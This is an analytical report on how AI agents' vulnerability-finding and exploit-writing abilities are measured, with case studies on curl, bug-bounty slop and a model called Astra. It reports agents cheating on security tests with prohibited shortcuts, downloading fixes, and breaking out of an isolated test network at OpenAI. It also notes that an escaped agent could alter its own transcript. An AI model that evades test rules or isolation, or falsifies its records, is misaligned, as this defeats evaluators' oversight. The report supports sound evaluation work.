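ExploitGym's execution check largely rules out hallucinated successes. An agent that retrieves a secret only unauthorised code can reach has achieved the forbidden effect, even if some of its reasoning was false. But someone else had already found and triggered the flaw, so the score is of little use for judging whether agents can find flaws themselves.

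SEC-bench Pro leaves more of the search to the agent, but every task contains a flaw of the stated type in the stated files. An agent examining unfamiliar software doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. Much of the code it examines will be sound, and neither benchmark measures how many false alarms it would raise on such code.

These checks also don't show that the flaws were new to the models. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues break down their scores by disclosure date. Wang and colleagues argue that contamination is less of a concern because complete exploits for the flaws they used aren't widely available. This is reasonable for most flaws that automated tools found, but some of the kernel flaws come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include a working exploit and a written explanation.

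The other kernel flaws in ExploitGym come from syzbot, an automated tester that supplies a triggering program but no exploit. Comparing success rates on the two groups could help show whether published exploits affect the results. The comparison would have to adjust for difficulty, because people have already shown that the kernelCTF flaws are exploitable, while some syzbot flaws may not be.

One ExploitGym case is better evidence that the agent did not rely on memory. GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw that an automated tool had reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The input it received crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused an ordinary error in the normal version, so the agent had to work out for itself how to exploit the flaw. The exploit stopped working when the researchers switched the defences back on. The researchers selected this single case, so it shows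 that such a success is possible but not how common it is.

Shi and colleagues tested directly for memorization by asking GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 to complete the text of 19 of the online discussions from which they had built their cases. The only match was a phrase that already appeared in the prompt. Like the similar test by Evertz and colleagues, this doesn't rule out a vaguer memory. Remembering the discussions would also have helped little, because only three of the 75 considered whether the flaw was exploitable and none gave the label.

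### Where agents find answers during a test

During a test, agents can find answers in web write-ups and leftover configuration files, as they did in CAISI's cases. A project's version history may also contain the later change that fixed the flaw, and an agent with web access may find the patch or the benchmark itself.

Angulo and colleagues stress that this acquired contamination depends on the particular run. The same tasks can give a clean score on a closed network and a contaminated one on an open network, so the benchmark's creators can't guarantee that later users will get clean scores.

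SEC-bench Pro gives some idea of how much finding answers online can raise scores. In earlier runs, OpenAI's agents had internet access, and transcripts showed them opening the change that fixed one flaw and downloading the patch for another and the original triggering program for a third. Lee and colleagues therefore reran the 137 kernel tasks offline. GPT-5.5's score fell from 122 to 106 and GPT-5.4's from 105 to 72.

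The mixture formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of *m* from these drops, where *m* is now the share of tasks on which the agent can find and use an answer. For GPT-5.5, *m* is (122 − 106)/(137 − 106), or about 52%. For GPT-5.4, it is (105 − 72)/(137 − 72), or about 51%. We would expect such similar values if both agents could find the same answers online, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

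Lee and colleagues warn that the two sets of runs aren't a matched comparison. The later runs also used revised grading and no longer gave agents administrator rights for flaws that an ordinary user can trigger. Removing those rights could have a large effect by itself. When the researchers replayed 73 of GPT-5.5's proofs of concept from an evaluation that had allowed administrator rights, 49 stopped working without them. Measuring the effect of lookups would require running the same tasks under the same rules with and without internet access. The researchers describe offline reruns only for the kernel tasks, so lookups may have raised the browser scores.

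### Controls and their measured effects

Evaluators have three main controls: removing version history and leftover files, closing the network, and reviewing transcripts. There is less evidence about how much each one changes a score. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which restricting access to later code changes lowered agents' measured performance. The blog post *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) reports that two fixes to the benchmark lowered agents' success rates. These fixes targeted shortcuts in general, so the drop doesn't show how much finding answers alone had raised scores.

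CAISI found that agents succeeded by finding solutions online in at least 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges. That is far below the rough estimate for SEC-bench Pro, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI counted only the cheating its review found, as a share of all logs, including those in which the agent failed. Agents may also have less reason to search for answers to challenges they can solve without help.

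*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used language models to review transcripts because there were too many for people to read them all. For each benchmark, the models receive a list of known forms of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a general category for anything else. They can also flag solutions that the benchmark's designers didn't intend. A web search for a challenge's solution should be easy to spot this way, but it is harder to tell when an agent has read a useful page during ordinary research and used it later without saying so.

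Transcript review is most useful when evaluators can't close the network completely. VEX-Bench, for example, requires agents to look up the library flaw, since the prompt contains only its CVE number. Shi and colleagues rely instead on their labels not being public. This works for their task because a description of the flaw doesn't establish whether a particular project is affected. It wouldn't work for exploit writing, where a public exploit is most of the answer.

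Telling agents not to look for answers is a weak safeguard. Angulo and colleagues don't count it as a control, because it depends on the compliance of the system being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, all five tried prohibited actions or other shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Shortcuts don't always involve finding an answer, and attempts can fail, but a score that depends on agents following the rules needs an independent check that they did.

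Closing the network can also fail. In July 2026, agents broke out during a test on ExploitGym at OpenAI, so the affected scores need review. Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for.

An agent that has broken out may be able to alter its transcript, so the transcript is no longer dependable evidence. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring network traffic from outside the test environment and checking afterwards that the isolation held. They also suggest planting distinctive text in the answer files, which can reveal later that an agent has read them, but none of these measures prevents a breach.

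Few published scores come with enough information to judge whether the agent found answers during the test. In Angulo and colleagues' audit, 21 documents reported evaluations in which the system could reach information outside its training. Only one clearly described a relevant control, such as restricting the network or reviewing transcripts, and seven more mentioned the subject without enough detail. The coders disagreed over this category, so the exact counts are uncertain. A reader who sees only a model's name and score usually can't tell whether the agent had internet access or whether anyone checked how the agent used it.

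## Searches for unknown vulnerabilities in real software

Searching current software for flaws that nobody has reported avoids much of the contamination that affects benchmarks. The best evidence of a discovery is confirmation from the software's maintainers that the flaw is real and new to them. They know what the program is supposed to do and can compare the claim with private reports.

Confirming a claimed vulnerability takes a lot of work. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the curl project, whose development he leads, received 45 claims in one email in November 2026. Curl is software for transferring data over the internet, and he roughly estimates that it has 30 billion installations. The maintainers filed each claim as a separate issue, studied it, and either gave it a severity level or ruled that it wasn't a vulnerability. They needed days to reach a first verdict on all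 45.

Comparing searches requires knowing which model each used, what software it examined, how many candidate vulnerabilities it reported, what share proved real, who confirmed them, and how much human work and money the search took. Few published accounts give all of these facts.

### New flaws that resemble old ones

An agent may find a flaw that closely resembles a newly published one. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces new CVEs and their fixes, many researchers feed them to AI tools to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. A flaw found this way is still new and worth fixing. But somebody else had already worked out what kind of mistake to look for and roughly where, so the find is weaker evidence that an agent can discover flaws without that guidance.

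Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing, or even realising, that it affected security. An agent searching an older release might then spot the flaw because it trained on the corrected code. A search of CVE records would find no match and wrongly suggest that the flaw was unknown.

If an agent finds a flaw that someone else has already reported privately, that is about as good evidence against recall as finding a flaw nobody else had found, because the agent can't have memorized a private report. Two people often find the same unpublished flaw. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) warns that duplicates were likely to rise after curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July.

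That holds only while the earlier report stays private. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and the details may be online for several weeks before the CVE record appears. An agent with web access could read somebody else's report during that time and present the flaw as its own discovery.

### How to test for rediscovery

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model falling back on a known flaw. OpenAI ran Astra, its most capable released model, on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in V8. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different CVE, from 2024, and used that to run code.

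An evaluator who noticed only that the agent had used an unassigned flaw might have credited it with discovering that flaw. For the same reason, the 159 ExploitGym exploits that used a flaw other than the assigned one may not all be discoveries. Astra identified the CVE it was using, but a model could recall a known CVE without naming it.

Several checks would catch most rediscoveries, and the simplest is to run the proof of concept on the newest source code as well as the latest release. If it fails on the newest source code, somebody has probably fixed the flaw already. Testing only the release can miss this, because a fix may be in the public source code for weeks before users receive it.

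Evaluators can also search the project's issue tracker, mailing lists and change history for mentions of the faulty function. This works better than searching for a description, since two people may describe the same flaw differently. Evaluators then need to compare the earliest public trace of the flaw with the model's knowledge cutoff and the date of the model's search. Only the maintainers can check for private reports.

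A new flaw that closely resembles a published one needs a further test, because memory of the published flaw may have helped the model find it. An evaluator could repeat the search without web access, using a model whose training ended before the most similar flaw was published. If the older model also finds the new flaw, memory of the published one can't explain its success. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model may just be less capable.

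### What the searches of 2025 established

In an early example from late 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in a development version of the database SQLite, and the maintainers fixed it before it reached an official release. The agent was searching for variants, so it started from recent changes to the code and looked for related problems. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more flaws, mostly in open-source software such as FFmpeg. The agent found and reproduced each one, and a human expert reviewed each report before Google sent it. The announcement didn't include the number of candidates the experts had rejected.

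In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published results from his tests of OpenAI's o3. He first tested it on a flaw he had found himself in ksmbd, a file-sharing server in the Linux kernel, giving it about 3,300 lines of relevant code. Over 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times and produced 28 false alarms. In most of the other runs, it wrongly concluded that there was no flaw.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but another run described a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899. This was a real discovery, and o3's training had ended before anyone published either flaw. The discovery also depended heavily on Heelan, who chose the code and read through the output to find the report of the new flaw.

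Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested two coding agents on 11 open-source web applications written in Python. Its security team judged that 46 of the findings from Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 (14%) and 21 of those from OpenAI's Codex running o4-mini (18%) were real vulnerabilities. Repeating the same prompt on one application produced 3, 6 and then 11 findings, so a single run was a poor guide to what the agent could find. Semgrep has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents need help, but its results agree with Heelan's. In 2025, models could find new flaws, but people had to discard several false claims for each real one.

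### OpenAnt and the cost of a cheap check

In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) tried to automate the discarding. They chose real software over public benchmarks to avoid contamination. Their system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, searched eight open-source projects without human help. The table shows how many functions remained after each stage.

| Stage | Functions remaining |
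|---|---|
| All functions in the eight projects | 64,132 |
| Outside data can reach the function | 2,281 |
| A model judges it exploitable from outside | 586 |
| A model flags a possible vulnerability | 376 |
| A model playing a remote attacker finds a workable attack | 190 |
| A generated test reports that the attack works | 144 |

The whole search cost $1,461, or about $10 for each of the 144 reproduced findings. These findings aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, because in the last stage a model writes the attack, the environment it runs in and the script that reports the result. PoC-Gym also relied on success tests written by the agent, and many invalid exploits passed them.

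The 76% reproduction rate, which Korda and Evron call "independent validation" of the previous stage, is not very independent because a related model writes the test from the same finding and may repeat the same misunderstanding. They report no confirmation from maintainers. In PoC-Gym's runs without a path, only 22 of 52 passing programs reached the real flaw. If the same share held here, about 60 of the 144 findings would be real. The two systems differ too much to treat that as an estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on an unmeasured error rate.

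The findings are also concentrated in a few projects. Flowise and n8n, two workflow automation platforms, account for 113 of the 144. In OpenSSL, a cryptographic library with decades of audits behind it, the system flagged 28 functions, kept 3 and reproduced 1, at a cost of $443. The base-rate argument implies a low yield like this for well-audited software.

Searching real projects doesn't fully solve the contamination problem either. WordPress and OpenSSL are among the most discussed programs, and the models' training data very likely included both their code and accounts of their past flaws. Comparing the 190 findings with published CVEs and later fixes would show how many were new.

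### One program, many searches

Curl is a particularly informative case because several organisations searched it within a few months, and the same maintainers judged the results.

| Date in 2026 | Search or event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | One low-severity flaw |
| June | Release after a wider community search | 18 flaws fixed |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing further |
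| Days later | AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis | Six CVEs |
| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | One high-severity flaw |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claims, 5 confirmed |

The early results suggest that a search that reports no flaws is weak evidence that none exist. SecurityWeek reported that one of the 18 flaws fixed in June had been in curl since 2001, so it was already there when Mythos searched the code in May. False alarms get more attention than missed flaws because somebody has to deal with them, while a missed flaw goes unnoticed until another search finds it.

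In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort presents the August results as a win for AISLE over the two larger companies. The flaws were real, but the searches weren't a controlled comparison. They may have differed in instructions, computing effort and human involvement, and the maintainers had by then fixed the flaws Mythos had found. Three weeks later, Anthropic's scanner found a flaw that Stenberg considers one of the worst in curl for a long time. It was the first the project had rated high severity since 2023.

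AISLE's record is still the strongest in this group. When curl published the company's audit on 14 October, Stenberg credited AISLE with finding 35 CVEs in curl over about a year, more than any other group or individual had found. AISLE attributes 18 of the 24 CVEs in that day's release to the audit. There is little doubt that the flaws were real, because curl's maintainers confirmed them and published the fixes.

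The model's share of this work is harder to determine. Stenberg describes several AISLE engineers spending a lot of time on it and praises the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. The result therefore shows what experts can do with the tool, not how often an agent working alone would succeed.

AISLE reports that its August scan raised 29 issues, of which six received CVEs and one was a false positive. Most of the other 22 were presumably ordinary bugs. The scan's precision was 21% if every issue counts as a claimed vulnerability, or 97% if the company claimed only to have found bugs.

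The same question applies more strongly to the November results from OSS Scanner, because Anthropic labelled all 45 findings as vulnerabilities. Each came with a program to reproduce it. The maintainers confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. Following the advice in the last finding would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The scanner correctly identified a problem in the code in 41 of 45 cases, but a vulnerability in only five. Most of its errors were real bugs that it wrongly labeled exploitable, and running the reproducer can't expose such errors. Stenberg complains that AI tools often construct combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

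The 11% figure is partly due to curl having recently raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities. But ordinary bugs made up 80% of these claims, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. The stricter standard may explain some of that gap, but the rest suggests that the scanner too often classified ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

The scanner rated one of its curl findings medium severity and 44 low, but the maintainers rated none medium and only five low. In Anthropic's own account of Mythos, by comparison, contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the model's severity ratings. Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner uses, and all of the curl findings were near the boundary between a bug and a vulnerability, where disagreement is most likely. Even so, contractors who confirm a model's severity ratings may be more generous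 than maintainers who have to publish an advisory and fix the code.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

A confirmed vulnerability may still be very hard to exploit. The high-severity curl flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine using curl, and Anthropic's report included a complete reproduction. But an attack would depend on the exact system, the size of the upload and several other conditions. Stenberg expects most attempts would only crash the program, which is why the project didn't rate the flaw critical.

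An experiment from January 2026 tested only the exploitation stage, starting with a flaw that somebody had already found. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes asking agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, with modern defences switched on and further restrictions added. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six set-ups. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four.

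No public exploit for this flaw existed, so the agents can't have copied one from their training data. They may well have used general techniques for attacking JavaScript interpreters, as a human expert would. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can turn a new flaw into a working exploit, but not that it can find the flaw. QuickJS is also far smaller than the engines in major browsers.

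A working exploit is not always a complete attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that Astra could run code through an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular ran the test with the browser's sandbox turned off. The sandbox keeps such code away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would need a second flaw to escape it on an ordinary installation.

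### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI made the most consequential claim about unknown vulnerabilities in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, hardened systems (those with strong extra defences) and build working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

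OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level, the first model the company had placed there. The system card appeared two days later with more of the evidence.

Astra's ExploitBench result is weak evidence about unknown flaws. The model scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI suspects that memory of old vulnerabilities inflated the score. The company therefore built a second version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, which had only reached the High level.

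This test is a version of ExploitBench, so it still mainly measures whether a model can exploit flaws that somebody else has found. While working on these tasks, however, Astra happened to find and use two other flaws that, according to OpenAI, nobody had known about.

The most direct evidence comes from tests on a browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra received the source code, a goal and common research tools, and could use the web and up to 64 subagents. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

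In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the tested version lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI's two accounts of the kernel result differ. *Path to Astra* describes the model combining several flaws into a chain, whereas the system card describes it using one of the several flaws it had found. The exploit worked either way, but a chain would suggest more difficult work.

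OpenAI calls all the flaws previously unknown and told the maintainers about them, but it does not say whether the maintainers agreed or whether it searched for earlier reports. The kernel flaws were present in the latest source code, so there was probably no public fix for Astra to copy. The browser exploit worked on the latest stable release, which is slightly weaker evidence because a fix might already have been visible in the development code, and Astra had web access. Naming the products before they have patches would be irresponsible, but publishing the CVE numbers once the fixes are out would let outsiders check whether the flaws were new.

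OpenAI's system card also doesn't report precision or the number of candidate flaws that Astra or the experts rejected. This matters less for a decision about capability than it would for a scanning service, because a working exploit on the official release shows that Astra succeeded despite any false leads.

The number of attempts matters more. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" long tests on real targets, but describes only two, both successful. Two successes in two attempts would be an impressive record. If eight other attempts failed, Astra would still be dangerous, but the claim about "many" hardened systems would be much weaker.

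Sandbox Bench, an internal test, has 22 challenges based on real software, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are unknown to the public. Astra recovered the protected secret in 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. The models could not have memorized published accounts of the undisclosed flaws, so this is some of the best evidence in the card that the improvement is real.

Irregular's outside evaluation partly supports the same conclusion. Its FrontierCyber test sets goals on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the models had no access to the public internet. Astra met 86 of the 226 goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Some goals can be reached with a known flaw, so not all of these successes are discoveries. But Astra also found and exploited several unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database.

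However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model met any of the seven goals in the hardest category. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own browser and kernel results. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and may have allowed different amounts of time. Neither published account gives enough detail to tell.

There is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-defended software without expert guidance, but less evidence that it can do so in "many" such systems. Treating the model as Critical anyway seems reasonable, since underrating it could be very harmful. The rating is a judgement about what safeguards the model needs, so it shouldn't be quoted as a measurement of how often Astra succeeds.

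### Missing denominators

The table sets out the main searches of 2026 side by side. A dash means that the account described above gives no figure.

| Search | Candidates raised | What held up | Who confirmed it | Human role | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAnt, eight projects | 376 | 190 kept, 144 reproduced | The system itself | None during the search | $1,461 |
| AISLE, curl, about a year | — | 35 CVEs | Curl's maintainers | Several engineers | — |
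| OSS Scanner, curl, November | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs | Curl's maintainers | Maintainers reviewed every claim | — |
| Astra, browser | — | One working exploit chain | OpenAI's experts | Supervision and checking | 41 hours |
| Astra, kernel | — | One working exploit | OpenAI's experts | Supervision and checking | 12 hours |

None of the five rows combines a full count of candidates, independent confirmation and a cost. OpenAnt has the most complete count but the weakest confirmation. The curl searches have excellent confirmation, but even the 45 claims from OSS Scanner are only those that Anthropic sent, and the scanner may have raised and discarded many more.

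A count of confirmed vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without the number of candidates the model raised. Suppose a company announces 20 confirmed vulnerabilities, and an expert needs half an hour to judge each candidate. If the model raised 25 candidates, it was right 80% of the time and the review took 12.5 hours. If it raised 2,000, it was right 1% of the time and the review took 1,000 hours. The announcement would look the same in both cases, although hallucinations would account for only 2.5 hours of review in the first and 990 in the second.

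The number of flaws that a search missed is harder to obtain, because nobody knows how many a program contains. Researchers can estimate the number missed from the overlap between two independent searches of the same version of a program. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including five that the first also found. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about a quarter of all the flaws, which would put the total at around 60. The two teams together found 30, so both would have missed about 30.

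The true total is probably higher than the estimate, since some flaws are easier to spot and both teams will tend to find those. The bias gets worse if both teams use the same model, because they will often overlook the same flaws. A rough estimate would still be better than none, and maintainers of heavily searched projects such as curl already receive the overlapping reports needed to make one.

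## Records from bug reports, public exploit code and investigated attacks

Companies that use AI to search for flaws usually announce what they found and leave out what they got wrong. Other people see the mistakes: maintainers who receive bug reports from strangers, analysts who sort through exploit code that anyone can publish, and investigators who reconstruct attacks. None of them sees a random sample of what models produce, because maintainers see only the reports people choose to send, analysts only the code people choose to publish, and investigators only the attacks they detect.

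### The reports sent to curl

Stenberg has written about curl's vulnerability reports often enough for outsiders to track them across several generations of models. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% before 2025 to below 5% in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*.

Many of the bad reports were "AI slop", text that a model had generated and the sender apparently hadn't checked. Stenberg (2026) examines one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk. The report attributes a nonexistent crash to a made-up function and includes an invented debugger session with false values for the processor's registers. Running the supposed exploit once would have exposed these fabrications, so probably neither the model nor the sender ran it.

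Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, one of his weekly emails, mentions several very accurate reports, most of them from one researcher, as well as two reports whose reproduction code didn't use curl.

The table gives rough yearly totals based on the confirmation rates, the pace of reports given in *Nödrop* (an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen), and Stenberg's statement to Computer Weekly that reports doubled from 2024 to 2025.

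| Period | Reports a year at that pace | Share confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 90 | About 15% | About 13 | About 75 |
| 2025 | About 175 | Under 5% | Fewer than 9 | More than 165 |
| April 2026 | About 365 | 15–16% | About 55 | About 310 |

The share of real reports fell in 2025 mostly because curl received many more bad ones. If it had received the same 13 real reports as in 2024, the share would still have dropped to about 7%.

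Obvious slop can't account for the whole drop to 5%. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were slop. If the other 80% had been as good as in earlier years, about 12% of all reports would have been real, so those reports must have become worse too. Stenberg calls them "human slop" but suspects that AI was behind many of them. Nobody knows how many people used a model, or how, so the 5% doesn't measure any model's precision.

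### The end of curl's bounty

Curl's bug bounty paid for confirmed vulnerabilities, and LWN, a Linux and free-software news site, reports that Stenberg tried several ways to keep it going. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. Early in 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. The project closed the bounty at the end of January and moved its reports from HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform, to GitHub.

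GitHub was a poor replacement, so curl went back to HackerOne in March. The reports it then received were far better. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the confirmation rate had returned to its 2024 level.

Curl stopped paying at almost the same time as the tools improved, so its record can't show which change mattered more. Stenberg mainly credits the tools. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he points out that HackerOne had done almost nothing new and that many other projects saw the same improvement. People from more than 20 of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed this in a poll he ran on social media. He calls the poll unscientific, and people with similar experiences were probably more likely to answer. But so many projects are unlikely to have changed their payments at once, so better tools probably explain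 much of the improvement.

### What was still wrong with the better reports

A few invented reports still got through. In mid-August, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, described a researcher whose AI had "grossly misled" him. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

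This doesn't mean the claims in the reports were usually right. In April, about 15% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% were ordinary bugs, so more than half were neither. Ordinary bugs averaged 43% in Stenberg's November figures, so if the confirmation rate stayed near 15%, about two in five reports were still neither. Some of these were duplicates. Others pointed to unclear documentation, a category that Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, mentions after a week in which curl confirmed one report out of seven.

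In 2025, the most common errors in model-generated reports were functions and crashes that did not exist. In 2026, they were real bugs wrongly reported as vulnerabilities. Stenberg also notes that reports now often come with good reproducers. Running a reproducer shows whether the reported crash is real, which would explain the change.

People also find it difficult to distinguish a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug. A different maintainer could have accepted some of the reports that count against the models.

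Meanwhile, the number of reports kept rising. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, writes that by May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was spending nearly all his working time on them. When the project reopened in August after its July break, the first report arrived within 30 minutes, but only seven came in the first week, according to Stenberg (2026). But in October, about ten reports a day arrived for at least several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

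He estimates in his slides that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would need 20 hours of work. The confirmation rate in April 2026 was about the same as in 2024, but the maintainers were rejecting roughly four times as many reports. Because of this workload, the project moved reports of minor flaws into the open, where more people could help. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly recognisable as less than high severity.

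### Google's freeze and Apple's limits

Google's experience looks like the opposite of curl's. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty program, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

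"Not valid" could mean that the flaw was invented, too minor to count, or already reported. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* describes the reports as hallucinations, but Google doesn't claim that in its statement.

Earlier, in March, the team that runs the bounty objected to hallucinations about how to trigger a flaw and to bugs with little security impact, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The article says that Google would no longer accept AI-generated reports, but in the sentence InfoWorld quotes, Google only demands better proof for some groups of projects. Acceptable proof included a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service.

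If most of the bad reports were inventions, this rule should have helped a lot, because nobody can reproduce a crash that doesn't happen. Yet Google froze the programme about six months later. The rule may have covered too few projects, or people may have ignored it and kept sending reports without proof, which still take time to reject. Many reports may also have described real but trivial bugs, which pass a reproduction test. Google hasn't published a breakdown that would settle this.

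Apple's case is known only at second hand, from *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), which cites a Financial Times report that Apple had limited how many open reports each researcher can have. The bad reports described either made-up flaws or purely theoretical risks. Bynario, a security startup, said it had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS, one of which could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple's system blocked the report of that flaw because Bynario had reached its limit. Bynario has an interest in the story, but any cap that ignores the quality of reports will sometimes block a report of a real flaw.

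*Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for staff of the browser project Chromium, warns that AI-generated bug reports may contain nonexistent functions, impossible records of which function called which, and plausible explanations of how an attacker could reach a flaw that is in fact unreachable. It tells staff not to analyse a report in detail unless it has a simple proof of concept that looks workable or a credible crash record. The guide also says that many AI reports refer to much older versions of Chrome, apparently because the models draw on public exploit information, and so describe flaws that Google patched long ago. The guide has no date, so it may describe older models.

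Duplicate reports, unlike hallucinated ones, describe real flaws. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, said in a discussion reported by Elektroniktidningen that flaws found with widely available tools may turn up again the next day. If a programme counts duplicates as invalid, its success rate could therefore fall as models improve, because more people would find the same flaws.

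Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for companies, said that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026 and that most were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. That month, curl, which no longer paid for reports, saw their quality improve. Similar tools were presumably available to both groups of reporters, so money may explain part of the difference. People have more reason to send unchecked reports when one in a hundred might earn a bounty.

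The comparison is only suggestive, because Bugcrowd's clients differ from curl in much more than payment, and Stenberg himself doubts that money fully explains the bad reports. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that curl's experience differs from that of many other programmes, since most of HackerOne's customers have somebody filter reports before their own staff see them. HackerOne sells such filtering, so it has an interest in this explanation, but filtering would change which reports reach a customer's staff.

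Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that Google spent much of 2026 praising AI for finding flaws that people had missed. Google's teams may have had better results than others because they checked the output before anyone had to act on it. This seems more likely than the models working well inside Google and badly everywhere else.

### Exploit code on GitHub

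Anyone can publish a supposed exploit without a maintainer's approval. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, reviews this material for its own products. By mid-August 2026 it had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups that year, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck's team used to accept about 51% of the exploits it reviewed on GitHub, but only about 45% in 2026.

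Only some of the other 55% are hallucinated exploits. VulnCheck most often rejects a repository because it contains no exploit, only a placeholder, a summary or a program that checks whether a system is vulnerable. Fake exploits written by AI are the second most common reason, but Peterson's text doesn't include a percentage for them. VulnCheck also rejects copies of other people's repositories, even though the copies may work.

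One fake exploit supposedly targeted a memory error in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. An attacker can reach the flaw only through a particular kind of encryption, but the program used no encryption. It also waited for a connection that would have indicated control of the target, but it had none of the code needed to gain that control. Someone unfamiliar with the flaw could easily have mistaken the program for a real exploit.

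VulnCheck's reviewers recognise AI-generated code partly by its style, such as emojis and long, repetitive descriptions. A working exploit that a model wrote in a plain style would probably pass as human work, so the exploits labelled as AI-generated will tend to be the worst that models produce. The sample also depends on which flaws are in the news, because those attract more fakes. VulnCheck sells reviewed exploits, which gives it a reason to stress how bad the unreviewed ones are. Its data are still first-hand, and a fall of six points over thousands of reviews is unlikely to be chance.

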